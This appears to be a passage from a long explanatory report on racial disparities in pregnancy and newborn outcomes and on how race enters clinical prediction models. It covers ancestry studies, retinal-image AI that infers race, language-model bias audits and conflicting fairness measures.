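Another approach is to compare Black and White women in the same profession. *Persistence of Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Adverse Maternal and Birth Outcomes* covers 14,878 births to physicians in California between 2012 and 2019. Physicians are well paid and know how to get medical care, but 13.9% of Black physicians' babies were preterm, compared with 8.1% of White physicians'. This 5.8-point gap was no smaller than the 5-point gap among all Californians in 2023. Preeclampsia affected 9.4% of Black physicians and 4.7% of White physicians.

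The sample included only 467 births to Black physicians, 65 of them preterm. After adjustment, the gap in preterm birth was 7 percentage points, with an interval from 1 to 13. The adjusted gap in preeclampsia was 6 points, with an interval that included zero.

These results count against the idea that Black women have more preterm births only because they are poorer or less educated when they give birth. They don't identify the cause of the remaining gap. A genetic difference would affect physicians too, and so would discrimination at work or in the delivery room. Black physicians may also have grown up poorer or have less family wealth, which the birth records don't show.

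The researchers suggest that once individual circumstances are equal, the remaining disparity can reasonably be attributed to institutional and structural racism, but they did not measure racism. Van den Oord and Rowe made the same kind of inference about genes and birth weight. Without a measure of either racism or genes, attributing the remaining disparity to racism is no better supported than attributing it to genes.

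Braveman, Heck and colleagues (2015) surveyed 10,400 Black and White mothers in California and compared them at several levels of socioeconomic advantage in *The Role of Socioeconomic Factors in Black–White Disparities in Preterm Birth*. All the mothers were born in the US, so differences in immigration couldn't affect the comparison.

| Family income | Preterm births, Black women | Preterm births, White women |
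|---|---|---|
| At or below the poverty line | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Up to twice the poverty line | 12.7% | 7.5% |
| Two to four times | 11.4% | 7.9% |
| More than four times | 15.8% | 6.0% |

The gap in preterm birth between Black and White women was smallest among the poorest women and largest among the richest. After adjustment for many social and medical factors, among women above the poverty line, Black women had 1.82 times the odds of preterm birth that White women had. Below the line, the odds ratio was 1.14, which is compatible with no gap. The pattern was similar when Braveman and colleagues divided the women by education or neighborhood poverty. Among women who hadn't finished high school, the preterm rate was slightly higher for White women (12.7%) than for Black women (11.9%).

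An inherited difference that raised risk by the same amount in everyone would produce a racial gap among poor women too. There is almost none, which is evidence against the simplest genetic explanation. A genetic contribution that depends on circumstances is still possible, and Braveman and colleagues explicitly leave that open.

The gap in preterm birth closes at the lowest incomes because poor White women also have a high risk. White women's risk fell as income rose, while Black women's stayed between 11% and 16%. More education may lower Black women's risk somewhat, however, since the preterm rate was 14.9% among those with only a high school diploma and 10.7% among college graduates.

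Two problems make the result less certain. The interval for poor women, 0.78 to 1.65, overlaps the interval for better-off women, 1.42 to 2.34, so the true gaps could be closer together than the estimates suggest. The category "above the poverty line" is also very wide. Half of the White women in it had incomes more than four times the poverty line, compared with fewer than a quarter of the Black women. But income differences within that category can't fully explain the gap among better-off women, because the gap was largest in the highest income band.

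### Adjusting for neighborhood and medical history

Other studies start with the overall gap and adjust for possible explanations to see how much of it remains. In *Neighborhood Child Opportunity and Preterm Birth Rates by Race and Ethnicity*, Belanoff, Black and colleagues (2024) applied an index of neighborhood schools, health, environment and economic conditions to 267,553 births in the Boston, Worcester and Springfield areas of Massachusetts. More than half of Black infants were born into the lowest-rated category of neighborhood, compared with 12% of White infants.

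*Racial/ethnic differences in pre-pregnancy conditions and adverse maternal outcomes* (Meredith, Steimle and colleagues, 2024) examines the risk of severe preeclampsia among 8,729 women in nuMoM2b, a project that followed first-time mothers at eight American clinical centers. The analysis adjusts for illnesses the women had before pregnancy. Rayment-Jones and colleagues made similar adjustments in a study in South London. The table gives the ratio of Black to White women's risk in each study.

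| Study population and outcome | Unadjusted | Adjusted for social circumstances | Also adjusted for medical history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, preterm birth | 1.42 | 1.34 | 1.28 |
| South London, preterm birth | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.23 |
| South London, low birth weight | 1.69 | 1.66 | 1.74 |
| South London, stillbirth or newborn death | 1.64 | 1.63 | 1.57 |
| nuMoM2b, severe preeclampsia | 1.45 | 1.22 | 1.15 |

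In Massachusetts, neighborhood accounted for about a fifth of the excess in preterm births among Black women, and the full model accounted for a third. The full model adds education, insurance and marital status as well as medical history, so the increase can't be attributed to medical history alone. The medical conditions it adjusts for include preeclampsia and an earlier preterm birth. Preeclampsia is a mediator because it is a common reason to deliver a baby early, and an earlier preterm birth may have had the same cause as the current one. Adjusting for either can make the gap look better explained than it is.

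Deprivation explained almost none of the race difference in Rayment-Jones and colleagues' London study. Deprivation may matter less where health care is free, or the measure may have been too crude. It described the small area where a woman lived rather than her own household, and more than 60% of the records had no information on education. The study can't distinguish between these two explanations.

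The London gap in low birth weight widened after the last adjustment, from 1.66 to 1.74. Heavier mothers tend to have heavier babies, and smokers tend to have lighter ones. Black women in this population were more often obese than White women and smoked less, so both differences had probably masked part of the gap.

Measured causes appear to play a much larger role in the nuMoM2b data. Adjusting for age, income, education, insurance and body mass index removed half of the excess in severe preeclampsia, and adding earlier illnesses brought the reduction to two thirds. The interval after full adjustment, 0.99 to 1.34, just includes no difference. Meredith and colleagues estimated that cardiovascular conditions alone accounted for 36.6% of the association between race and severe preeclampsia, but the p-value was 0.07, so this could be a chance result.

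These numbers should be read with caution, partly because income was missing for 39% of Black women and 9% of White women, and the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. They also gave extra weight to women who had the complication, which pulls risk ratios toward 1. For example, if these women made up half of the weighted data, a true doubling of risk from 3% to 6% would appear as a ratio of about 1.4. The ratio of 1.45 therefore shouldn't be compared directly with ratios from other studies.

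Meredith and colleagues also tested their formulas as prediction models, and in these data a woman's medical history was a more useful input than her race. With race as the only input, the AUC was 0.50. Black women made up 13% of this group, so knowing who was Black did little to rank the other 87% by risk. Adding social factors and body mass index raised the AUC to 0.60, and adding earlier illnesses raised it to 0.65.

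### Hospital characteristics

A brachial plexus birth injury damages the nerves that run from a baby's neck to the arm, usually because they stretch during delivery. Some infants never regain full use of the arm. The way staff handle a difficult delivery could affect the risk, so differences between hospitals are an obvious possible explanation for any racial gap in these injuries.

In *The Association of Hospital Characteristics with Brachial Plexus Birth Injury*, Manske, Wise and colleagues (2026) analyzed a sample representing 25.4 million American births. Black infants had 62% higher odds of injury than White infants after adjustment for income, insurance, known risk factors and hospital characteristics such as size, ownership and level of care. Known risk factors probably don't explain the gap, because Black infants are less likely to be unusually large or to have a shoulder stuck during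 birth.

Infants born in the quarter of hospitals with the highest share of Black births had 35% higher odds of injury, whatever their race. But Manske and colleagues report that accounting for hospital characteristics did not shrink the racial gap.

Those two findings are hard to reconcile. If 60% of Black infants and 15% of White infants were born in those hospitals, an odds ratio of 1.35 would by itself create a racial gap of about 15%, and adjusting for the hospital should remove it. Manske and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate of 88% higher odds for Black infants, which did not account for hospital characteristics. The drop from 88% to 62% is about what this arithmetic would produce, but only two models fitted to the same births could show whether hospital characteristics explain it.

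Most of the gap would remain either way. Ownership and size are also poor measures of what happens in a delivery room, since two hospitals that match on both can have very different staff. Comparing Black and White infants born in the same hospital would remove differences between hospitals, but it would leave any difference in how a hospital treats its Black and White patients.

### Genetic ancestry

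Unlike the studies described so far, *Genetically Estimated Ancestry and the Risk of Pre-Eclampsia* measures something inherited. The researchers took DNA from 5,207 women at two hospitals in London and Kent, of whom 3,513 described themselves as White and 1,694 as Black. Preeclampsia affected 2,127 of the women, and the researchers matched the others to them by ethnicity and date of recruitment as a comparison group.

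To estimate ancestry, the researchers compared about 10,000 genetic markers with those of 26 reference populations around the world. They defined West African ancestry as genetic similarity to the Yoruba and Esan of Nigeria and the Mende of Sierra Leone. They then analyzed Black and White women separately to test whether ancestry mattered among women with the same recorded ethnicity.

| Recorded ethnicity | West African ancestry | Unadjusted odds ratio | Adjusted odds ratio |
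|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50–100%, compared with under 5% | 5.09 (2.89–9.45) | 6.46 (3.37–12.98) |
| Black | 50–84.9%, compared with 85–100% | 0.69 (0.54–0.88) | 0.60 (0.45–0.80) |

In both groups, women with more West African ancestry were more likely to have preeclampsia. Among Black women, those with the most West African ancestry had about 1.7 times the odds of those in the middle range. The study included too few women with East African ancestry for the researchers to draw conclusions about its link to preeclampsia.

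This is the best evidence so far for an inherited contribution to preeclampsia risk. The models adjust for blood pressure, age, weight, smoking, diabetes, type of conception, and personal and family history of preeclampsia, but they omit deprivation and birthplace, which is an important gap. Among Black Londoners, genetic ancestry is closely linked to where a woman's family came from. A woman with 90% West African ancestry probably has parents from Nigeria or a nearby country, while a woman with 60% may come from a Caribbean or mixed family. These women can differ in income, diet, housing and time since migration, and the ancestry estimate would include the effects of those differences, just as a race coefficient does.

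The choice of comparison group could also exaggerate the result. It excluded women with chronic hypertension, but 19% of the Black women with preeclampsia had the condition. Anything that raises the risk of chronic hypertension, whether inherited or social, will therefore look more strongly linked to preeclampsia than it is. Adjusting for blood pressure in early pregnancy only partly corrects this.

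### Errors in the ethnicity record

According to the DNA estimates, 11.3% of the women recorded as Black had less than half African ancestry, and 5.3% of those recorded as White had less than half European ancestry (5.2% when calculated from the paper's counts). Some mismatch is natural among women of mixed origin.

Eighty-four women recorded as White had at least 75% African ancestry, and 105 women recorded as Black had at least 75% European ancestry. Few such women would describe themselves that way, so some of these mismatches probably come from clerical errors or mixed-up blood samples. The researchers checked ethnicity against hospital records where they could and found disagreement in only 1% of cases. But this check could have missed both kinds of error, because one record may have been copied from the other and comparing records would not detect a switched sample.

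The odds ratio of 6.46 among White women depends heavily on the 105 with less than 10% European ancestry. When the researchers excluded them, the association stayed in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant. The ratio is also suspiciously large. In the American studies that Fasanya and colleagues reviewed, Black women had 1.24 to 2.30 times White women's risk of preeclampsia. It would be odd for mostly West African ancestry to matter several times more among women recorded as White than being Black does in the general population.

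The result among Black women is more robust. It remained significant after the researchers excluded 116 women with less than 10% African ancestry, and among the remaining women, those with less than half West African ancestry also had a lower risk. Any argument for an inherited contribution should rely on this result, not on the White women's odds ratio.

### Why ancestry did not improve the prediction

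The researchers then added West African ancestry to the Fetal Medicine Foundation's competing-risks model, which already uses recorded ethnicity. When the model used only maternal characteristics, adding ancestry raised the AUC by 0.0037 among White women and 0.0005 among Black women. When the model also used blood pressure, ultrasound and a blood test, the AUC rose by 0.0035 among White women and did not change among Black women. None of the increases was statistically significant.

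A real association can easily fail to improve a prediction. Blood pressure and medical history may already provide most of the predictive information that ancestry would add. Ancestry also matched recorded ethnicity for about nine in ten Black women and an even larger share of White women, and few White women had enough West African ancestry for it to matter.

The exception was the 184 White women whose ancestry and recorded ethnicity did not match. For them, adding ancestry raised the AUC of the model based on maternal characteristics by 0.067. This would be expected if the DNA data were correcting errors in the ethnicity field. A clinic could fix most such errors more cheaply by asking the woman again.

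The test added ancestry to a model that kept its race term, so it doesn't show how the model would perform with ancestry in place of race, or with neither.

### The smaller study of 2024

Many of the same researchers had already tried the method in *Association of genetic ancestry with pre-eclampsia in multi-ethnic cohorts of pregnant women* (Conti-Ramsden, de Marvao and colleagues, 2024), which covered 436 women in London and Manchester, most of whom had chronic hypertension. African ancestry predicted early-onset preeclampsia, which leads to delivery before 34 weeks. The odds for a woman with entirely African ancestry were 3.81 times those for a woman with none (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 14.14). The association remained after adjustment for neighborhood deprivation, which the larger study left out.

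The results for early and late preeclampsia disagree, which makes this explanation less convincing. In the early-onset model, adding genetic ancestry reduced the odds ratio for Black ethnicity from 2.00 to 0.82, as would be expected if ancestry were the real cause. In the late-onset model, ancestry had no significant association with preeclampsia, and adding it raised the odds ratio for Black ethnicity from 2.17 to 3.13.

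Early preeclampsia runs in families more strongly than late preeclampsia, so a true difference is possible. But only 29 women had the early form and 48 the late form, and the models had more than a dozen inputs. Ancestry and ethnicity are also closely correlated, which makes their separate odds ratios unstable. The larger study had 239 early cases but reports the association with ancestry only for preeclampsia as a whole, so it doesn't resolve the question.

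One other study, of Hispanic women in Los Angeles, has taken this approach. According to Conti-Ramsden and colleagues, it found that African ancestry was associated with more high blood pressure disorders of pregnancy, and Native American ancestry with fewer.

A percentage of ancestry is still a proxy, because it summarizes thousands of markers, most of which have nothing to do with pregnancy. Researchers are now investigating variants of the APOL1 gene, which occur in West African populations and raise the risk of kidney disease. If women with these variants had more preeclampsia than other Black women with similar ancestry and circumstances, that would be much stronger evidence of an inherited cause. Race would also become less useful as an input, because a test could identify the women who carry the variants.

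### Where the designs agree and conflict

The size of the racial gap depends on where women grew up and how well off they are, which is difficult to explain by an inherited difference that acts the same way in everyone. But the gap in preterm birth remained among women with similar jobs and after researchers adjusted for neighborhood and medical history, so current income and address explain at most part of it.

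Findings differ on how the gap varies with advantage. In Braveman and colleagues' California survey, it was widest among well-off women. In the national data that Pershad and colleagues analyzed, it was widest in the most vulnerable counties. Belanoff and colleagues found that it did not differ significantly between good and bad neighborhoods in Massachusetts. Some of this conflict may arise because a woman's own income can differ from the average conditions in her county. Until someone measures both in the same women, it isn't safe to assume that a race coefficient is too high or too low for well-off Black women.

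The evidence on preeclampsia is also mixed. In London, Black women with the most West African ancestry had the highest risk. In New York, African American women had a higher risk than women of sub-Saharan African origin, although African Americans typically have less African ancestry. Both findings can be true if ancestry and life in the United States each raise the risk, or if the African women in New York were unusually healthy migrants, but neither city's data can show which explanation is right.

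The evidence differs by outcome. For preterm birth, the differences by birthplace and income make a large social contribution likely, though this is less clear for the earliest births. For preeclampsia, there is reasonable evidence of both social and inherited contributions, but no good estimate of the size of either. For brachial plexus injury, the mechanism and the hospital results point toward care during labor. None of these studies examined success in vaginal birth after cesarean or lung disease in preterm infants, so they offer no direct evidence about what the race terms in the calculators for those two outcomes stood for.

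## How other inputs carry race after it is removed

The calculators for vaginal birth after cesarean (VBAC) and for lung disease in preterm infants no longer use race, but their estimates can still differ between Black and White patients. Some of that difference may be accurate. If chronic hypertension is more common in Black women than in White women and lowers the chance of a vaginal birth, a correct formula will give Black women lower estimates on average. A difference is harder to defend when an input partly stands in for race, or when its measurements are less accurate in one group.

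### How correlated inputs rebuild a race term

Developers who drop race usually refit the model to the same records, which shifts part of race's contribution onto inputs correlated with it. In an invented example, the risk of an outcome is 5%, plus 4 percentage points for women in group A and 10 points for women with chronic hypertension. The groups are the same size, and hypertension affects 20% of group A and 10% of group B. If the developers drop race, the coefficient for hypertension rises from 10 points to 10.8, because two thirds of the women with hypertension are in group A. The extra 0.8 points came from the race term, and the model now adds them to the predicted risk of every woman with hypertension, including those in group B.

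When race is removed from a linear model, the remaining inputs restore part of the race term's effect on the average gap between the groups. The share they restore equals R², the share of the variation in race that they predict. Here R² is 2%, so hypertension restores less than 0.1 of the 4 points. If R² were 80%, the remaining inputs would restore 3.2 of the 4 points, and removing race would have changed little on average.

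Single inputs differ greatly in how much they reveal about race. Body mass index reveals very little, predicting race with an AUC of only 0.55 in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022). Social inputs can reveal more. In the federal survey of new mothers used in *Black-white differences in chronic stress exposures to predict preterm birth* (Kim, Brennan and colleagues, 2024), 62% of Black women and 26% of White women received WIC, a food program for low-income families. By the formula above, WIC receipt alone gives an R² of about 7%. Whether a woman had insurance during pregnancy reveals almost nothing, because 85% of Black women and 89% of White women had it.

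An address can reveal far more about race where neighborhoods are segregated. In the North Carolina birth data, 74% of women in the Wake County tracts that were most deprived and had the most Black residents were Black, compared with 31% of all women in the study. The hospital also reveals race if Black and White women in a city give birth in different places. The timing of the first visit correlates with race to the extent that access to care does. A model that combines several of these inputs can recover much more of the race term than it could from any one of them.

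### The simulation of the revised VBAC formula

Researchers tested the revised VBAC formula for this effect by rebuilding it, looking up typical values of its inputs for each racial group, and running it on simulated patients. The average predicted chance of a vaginal birth was 47.6% for Black women, 48.6% for Asian women and 49.4% for White women, and the differences were statistically significant.

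Statistical significance means little here, because a simulation can include any number of patients, and with enough of them any gap becomes significant. A correct formula might also produce the predicted gap of 1.8 points between Black and White women if the groups differ in weight and treated hypertension. Only data from real births could show whether that gap is too large or too small. In Hikade and colleagues' national figures, White women's success rate after the revision was about 10 points higher than Black women's, so a gap of 1.8 points looks too small. If it is, the formula overestimates Black women's chances relative to White women's.

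The simulated patients also don't resemble the women who use the calculator. Their average chance of vaginal birth was about 48%, but 74% of the women in the registry behind the formula gave birth vaginally. Averages from separate sources can include women who would never attempt labor, and they don't show which characteristics occur together in the same woman. The simulation shows that the remaining inputs differ by race, but the effect of these differences is small compared with the old race term, which lowered the estimate in the earlier example by 16 points.

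### What a formula without race assumes about the gap

A formula that gives every racial group the same estimate must still set that estimate somewhere between the groups' averages. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculated that the current race-free equations for normal lung function set the normal value for Black adults 62% of the way from the old value for Black patients to the old value for White patients. This is equivalent to assuming that harmful exposures, such as pollution and hazardous work, caused 62% of the gap in lung function and that the rest was healthy variation. The 62% follows from the developers' decision to give four racial groups equal weight, not from any measurement of exposures.

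For the preeclampsia model, the same calculation gives 83% if its developers refit it without race and nothing else compensates. The Black woman's prior risk in the earlier example would move most of the way to the White woman's because only about 17% of the women in the data were Black.

### Inferring race from an image

Software that reads medical images may be able to detect a patient's race without a race field. Gichoya and colleagues showed that neural networks can identify patients' recorded race from chest X-rays and other scans, which radiologists can't do. The networks succeeded even when the images were too distorted for experts to use for diagnosis.

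The best example from newborn care is retinopathy of prematurity, an abnormal growth of blood vessels in the retina that can blind preterm infants. Software can screen for it in photographs of the back of the eye, which is usually darker in Black infants. To remove this difference, developers often convert each photograph into a grayscale map of the blood vessels, where a pixel's brightness represents the probability that it belongs to a main vessel.

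Coyner, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Biomarker-Based Artificial Intelligence with Risk of Racial Bias*, tested whether the conversion works. They used 4,095 photographs of 94 Black and 151 White infants, and trained neural networks to predict the race the parents reported. They then removed more and more information from the maps. An earlier version of their paper, *Not Color Blind* (2021), gives the results for 70 infants whose images were not used in training.

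| What the network saw | AUC for race, single image | AUC for race, all of an infant's images |
|---|---|---|
| Color photograph | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Vessel map | 0.959 | 0.995 |
| Vessel map with all vessels equally bright | 0.974 | 0.999 |
| The same, with vessels thinned to one pixel | 0.944 | 0.990 |
| Thinned map, only pixels with at least a 78% vessel probability | 0.795 | 0.943 |
| Thinned map, only pixels with at least a 94% vessel probability | 0.606 | 0.677 |
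| Blank image | 0.504 | 0.500 |

A network could identify race from the maps almost as well as from the color photographs. It could do so even from maps that kept only the faintest pixels and looked completely black to a person, with an AUC of 0.965 per infant. Its performance fell close to chance only after the researchers deleted most of the vessels.

The vessels themselves may differ. Earlier studies found wider retinal vessels in Black adults, but width can't be the whole answer, because thinning every vessel to one pixel barely changed the result. Coyner and colleagues think it more likely that the software that draws the maps works differently on darker eyes. Its developers trained it on a set of infants who were 93% White, and it traced more vessels in White infants' eyes. The photographs may also contribute, since Seely, McCall and colleagues (2021) note in *Impact of fundus pigmentation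 on retinal layer visibility* that image quality can be limited in darkly pigmented eyes. But Coyner and colleagues don't consider the software explanation complete, because the software was trained on grayscale images with adjusted contrast.

The study left out Asian, Hispanic and mixed-race infants, whose eyes may be harder to classify. All the infants had healthy retinal vessels, so differences in disease can't explain the result.

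A disease detector that infers race could use it as a shortcut. Zhou, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Race, oxygen exposure, and retinopathy of prematurity*, report that Black infants have consistently had lower rates of retinopathy severe enough to treat. A detector trained on such records could improve its average accuracy by lowering the score of any infant whose image looked like a Black infant's, but it would miss more of the Black infants who needed treatment. Coyner and colleagues report that existing detection software based on these maps performs well in various populations, though several of them may earn royalties from it.

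### Testing whether a model uses race

A model that could infer race doesn't necessarily use it to predict disease. A typical network turns an image into about a thousand numbers, and its last layer multiplies them by weights and adds them up to give the probability of disease. Another set of weights applied to the same numbers might give the patient's race, even if the disease prediction doesn't depend on that information.

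The usual test of whether a disease model uses race is to freeze the network, replace its last layer and train the new layer to predict race. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that if the new layer fails, the disease model can't be using race. If it succeeds, the output of the frozen layers contains information about race, but the original last layer may not have used it.

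Glocker and colleagues therefore combined several other tests. They trained a single network to predict disease, sex and race together, and checked whether the features that separated racial groups also separated sick patients from healthy ones. They also compared error rates after resampling the test patients so that the racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease. Among patients with abnormal X-rays in one dataset, the model wrongly cleared 23% of Black patients and 20% of White patients. After resampling, both figures were 20%, so the gap had come from the mix of patients. But a gap in detecting fluid around the lungs remained. The model detected 71% of cases in Black patients and 77% in White patients before resampling, and 72% and 78% after.

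Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 chest X-ray models with different methods and settings. Models that encoded more information about race also tended to have larger racial gaps in missed cases of fluid around the lungs (correlation 0.71). This suggests that many of the models used race, though a correlation across models can't prove that any one of them did. Training methods that discourage models from using race and similar characteristics as shortcuts closed the gaps at the original hospital without much loss of accuracy. But in 5 of 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic, the models that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere, so a hospital that buys such a model needs to check its fairness again on its own patients.

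### Language models and the stated race

Text allows a more direct test, because an auditor can change only the stated race. Patel and colleagues likewise changed only the race entry in the 2011 lung disease estimator. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) applies the method to language models, changing only the patient's race and sex in cases of acute pain. No published audit of this kind appears to cover advice on pregnancy or newborn care, so the evidence comes from other fields.

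Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a test of nine language models on 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds. According to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, the models were much more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients labeled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+, even when these weren't clinically necessary. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* found that ChatGPT-4o changed its recommendations when researchers altered the demographic labels on real case reports.

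*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, a newer audit covering dental X-rays, is more reassuring. It found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more confident when the patient was not White, but by less than half a point on a 100-point scale. Results may differ between studies because of the newer models or the tasks. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, had already found conflicting results among older models.

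The closest evidence from obstetrics comes from *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, which examined synthetic health records written by seven models. For preeclampsia, most of the models overrepresented Black patients by more than 10 percentage points. A model that exaggerates the association between Black race and preeclampsia might be slower to flag the condition in a White woman, but the study didn't test diagnosis.

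An audit of advice on preeclampsia would also need a standard for correct advice. The American checklist counts being Black as a risk factor, so a language model that changed its aspirin advice based on a woman's race could be following the guideline.

Changing the word that states a patient's race won't reveal every use of race, because the patient's name or the wording of a note can also suggest it. In notes from 18,646 hospital admissions for birth, the rates of stigmatizing and positive language differed by racial group. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) used a method that splits a language model's internal activity into separate features, and found one that responded both to mentions of Black identity and to stigmatizing associations. If weakening such a feature changes the model's answers, the model was using it, whether or not the note mentioned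 race.

### Measurements that are less accurate on darker skin

An input can carry race if its errors differ by race. Bashir, Salad and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for predicting and preventing adverse pregnancy outcomes*, give the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate oxygen in the blood by shining light through the skin and can read too high in Black patients. They warn that such errors can make a high-risk patient look low-risk.

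In newborn care, this error could affect the lung disease estimator even though the current version has no race term. Suppose staff aim for an oxygen reading of 92% and the sensor reads 2 points too high for an infant with darker skin. They will stop raising her oxygen when her true level is 90%. She might then be breathing 30% oxygen when an infant with equally damaged lungs and lighter skin is breathing 35%. The estimator uses the percentage of oxygen an infant breathes, so it would estimate a lower risk of lung disease for her.

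Checking the estimates against outcomes might not reveal the problem. If staff use the same kind of sensor at 36 weeks to decide whether she still needs oxygen, the error could also keep her from being diagnosed, and her low estimate would then look correct. Errors like this could account for part of the old race term, which lowered Black infants' predicted risk, but nobody has measured how much.

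Small errors in oxygen readings matter in preterm infants. Zhou and colleagues report that in large randomized trials, aiming for lower oxygen levels reduced the number of infants who needed treatment for retinopathy but increased deaths. A sensor that reads too high leads clinicians to keep an infant's oxygen lower than they intend. This might contribute to the lower rate of severe retinopathy among Black infants, for which researchers have proposed several explanations.

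Bashir and colleagues recommend calibrating devices for diverse populations. Adding race to the model would be a cruder correction, because skin color varies widely among people who report the same race.

### Records that hold less about some patients

A medical chart includes only the conditions that someone looked for. One input to the revised VBAC formula is whether a woman takes medication for chronic hypertension. If her hypertension is undiagnosed, this input is recorded as "no", and the formula overestimates her chance of a vaginal birth. If undiagnosed hypertension is more common in one racial group, these overestimates will be too, even though the formula uses the same input for every woman.

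*Inequities in prenatal neonatology consultation in high-mortality neonatal populations* reports that non-White women were less likely than White women to see a neonatologist before an extremely early birth. At the White women's rate, 11 more of the 85 non-White women would have had a consultation. Parents use these consultations to decide about resuscitation, so a survival model fitted to such records would partly reflect unequal access to advice.

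Developers who require a test exclude patients who never had it, but dropping the test loses a direct measurement. In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, Harris, Wang and colleagues (2026) dropped cholesterol, kidney function and blood sugar from a heart disease model for adults because too many results were missing. Their selection procedure then kept Black race and Hispanic ethnicity among the model's eight predictors. The paper doesn't test whether the laboratory results would have made race unnecessary, but race can add more to a prediction when direct measurements are absent.

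### Replacing race with measured circumstances

Many critics of race terms would rather measure the circumstances that race stands in for. The easiest measure to obtain is a deprivation index, because a hospital can look it up from a patient's address. But the index describes an area, and assigning the area's average to each resident is a mistake known as the ecological fallacy. If 30% of the women in a neighborhood are poor, the index gives every woman there the same score, whether or not she is poor. A race term has the same fault, since it also assigns an individual her group's average.

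In the most deprived tracts with the most Black residents in Wake County, North Carolina, 14.0% of Black women and 8.6% of White women had a preterm birth. A model that used only the type of tract would give all of them a risk of 12.6%, which is 1.4 percentage points too low for the Black women and 4 points too high for the White women.

How well an index can replace race also depends on how much of the racial gap it explains. In Massachusetts, adjusting for neighborhood removed about a fifth of Black women's excess risk of preterm birth, and in South London, adjusting for deprivation removed almost none. A model that replaced race with either measure would lose most of what race had contributed.

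Adding birthplace to a model that includes race would help more than replacing race with birthplace. In the national data, 8.2% of Black immigrants and 7.2% of US-born White women had a preterm birth. A model with birthplace but not race would wrongly rank Black immigrants as lower risk than US-born White women, because immigrants as a whole have a lower risk.

Distance to care is also easy to calculate from an address, but it doesn't show whether a nearby hospital will accept a woman's insurance or let her attempt a vaginal birth. Experience of discrimination comes closest to what many critics think race stands for, but it is the hardest to collect data on. Kim and colleagues planned to include perceived discrimination in their models of preterm birth but dropped it, along with neighborhood safety and social support, because too many answers were missing. A clinic would also have to ask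 every patient about it, and some might not want to tell the hospital.

It is hard to tell from Kim and colleagues' models how much social inputs add. The models used 46 variables, including income, education, partner violence and homelessness, and reached AUCs of 0.754 to 0.765, slightly above the median of 0.73 for models of preterm birth. But two of the most important inputs were the number of prenatal visits and early rupture of the membranes. A pregnancy that ends at 30 weeks leaves less time for visits, and the membranes often rupture shortly before a preterm birth. Neither input is available at a first appointment, so the AUCs are weak evidence of how well social circumstances would predict risk at that point. Kim and colleagues also excluded 39% of the eligible women because of missing data, and these women may have had different circumstances from those who remained.

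Meredith and colleagues' data on severe preeclampsia give a clearer figure. Adding social factors and body mass index raised the AUC by 0.10, but the researchers added them alongside race rather than in place of it, and the figure combines the effects of both additions.

Replacing race with circumstances also assumes that the same circumstances have the same effect in every group. Kim and colleagues found that low education and partner violence helped predict preterm birth only among Black women, and that separate models for Black and White women performed at least as well as a combined model. If that pattern is real, a single formula without race would give these factors too little weight for Black women and too much for White women, even if the clinic measured them perfectly.

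## Fairness measures for models with and without race

A model can fit one group of patients better than another whether or not it uses race. The result of an audit depends on which errors the auditor counts. Researchers have proposed several definitions of a fair model, but no realistic model can satisfy all of them when an outcome is more common in one group than in another.

### What each measure protects

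Calibration concerns the model's estimates. The other three measures in the table assess decisions, so they need a threshold above which the model flags a patient.

| Measure | Formula for each group | Patient it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration within groups | average predicted risk = share of patients who have the outcome | A woman who relies on the number to make her own choice |
| Equal sensitivity | flagged patients with the outcome ÷ all patients with the outcome | A patient who will have the outcome and could go unnoticed |
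| Equal false-positive rate | flagged patients without the outcome ÷ all patients without it | A patient who won't have the outcome and could get needless treatment |
| Equal selection rate | flagged patients ÷ all patients | A patient whose group's illnesses often go unrecorded |

In preeclampsia screening, the detection rate is the sensitivity and the screen-positive rate is the selection rate. Computer scientists often call equal sensitivity "equal opportunity" and an equal selection rate "demographic parity" or "statistical parity".

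*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* measures a group's calibration by subtracting each person's predicted risk from their outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and averaging the differences. The result is positive when the model underestimates the group's risk on average and negative when it overestimates it. Because errors in opposite directions can cancel out, a stricter test compares predicted and observed risk at every level of risk within each group.

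Auditors must also decide how large a gap to tolerate. Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024), in *Preparing for the bedside*, accept differences of up to 10 percentage points and selection-rate ratios between 0.8 and 1.25. The limits for ratios come from the "four-fifths rule", which *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* traces to American employment discrimination law. These limits are conventions with no clinical basis. A sensitivity of 90% in one group and 81% in another would be within both limits, although the model would miss 10% of cases in the first group and 19% in the second.

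### Why the measures conflict

The conflict follows from arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group that has the outcome, and let the positive predictive value (PPV) be the share of flagged patients who have it. The model correctly flags p × sensitivity of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false alarms. Dividing the false alarms by the share of the group without the outcome gives:

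false-positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × sensitivity

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 60% and a PPV of 15% in each of two groups of 1,000 women, but the outcome affects 6% of one group and 3% of the other.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Women who have the outcome | 60 | 30 |
| Of these, women flagged | 36 | 18 |
| All women flagged | 240 | 120 |
| False alarms | 204 | 102 |
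| Women without the outcome | 940 | 970 |
| False-positive rate | 21.7% | 10.5% |

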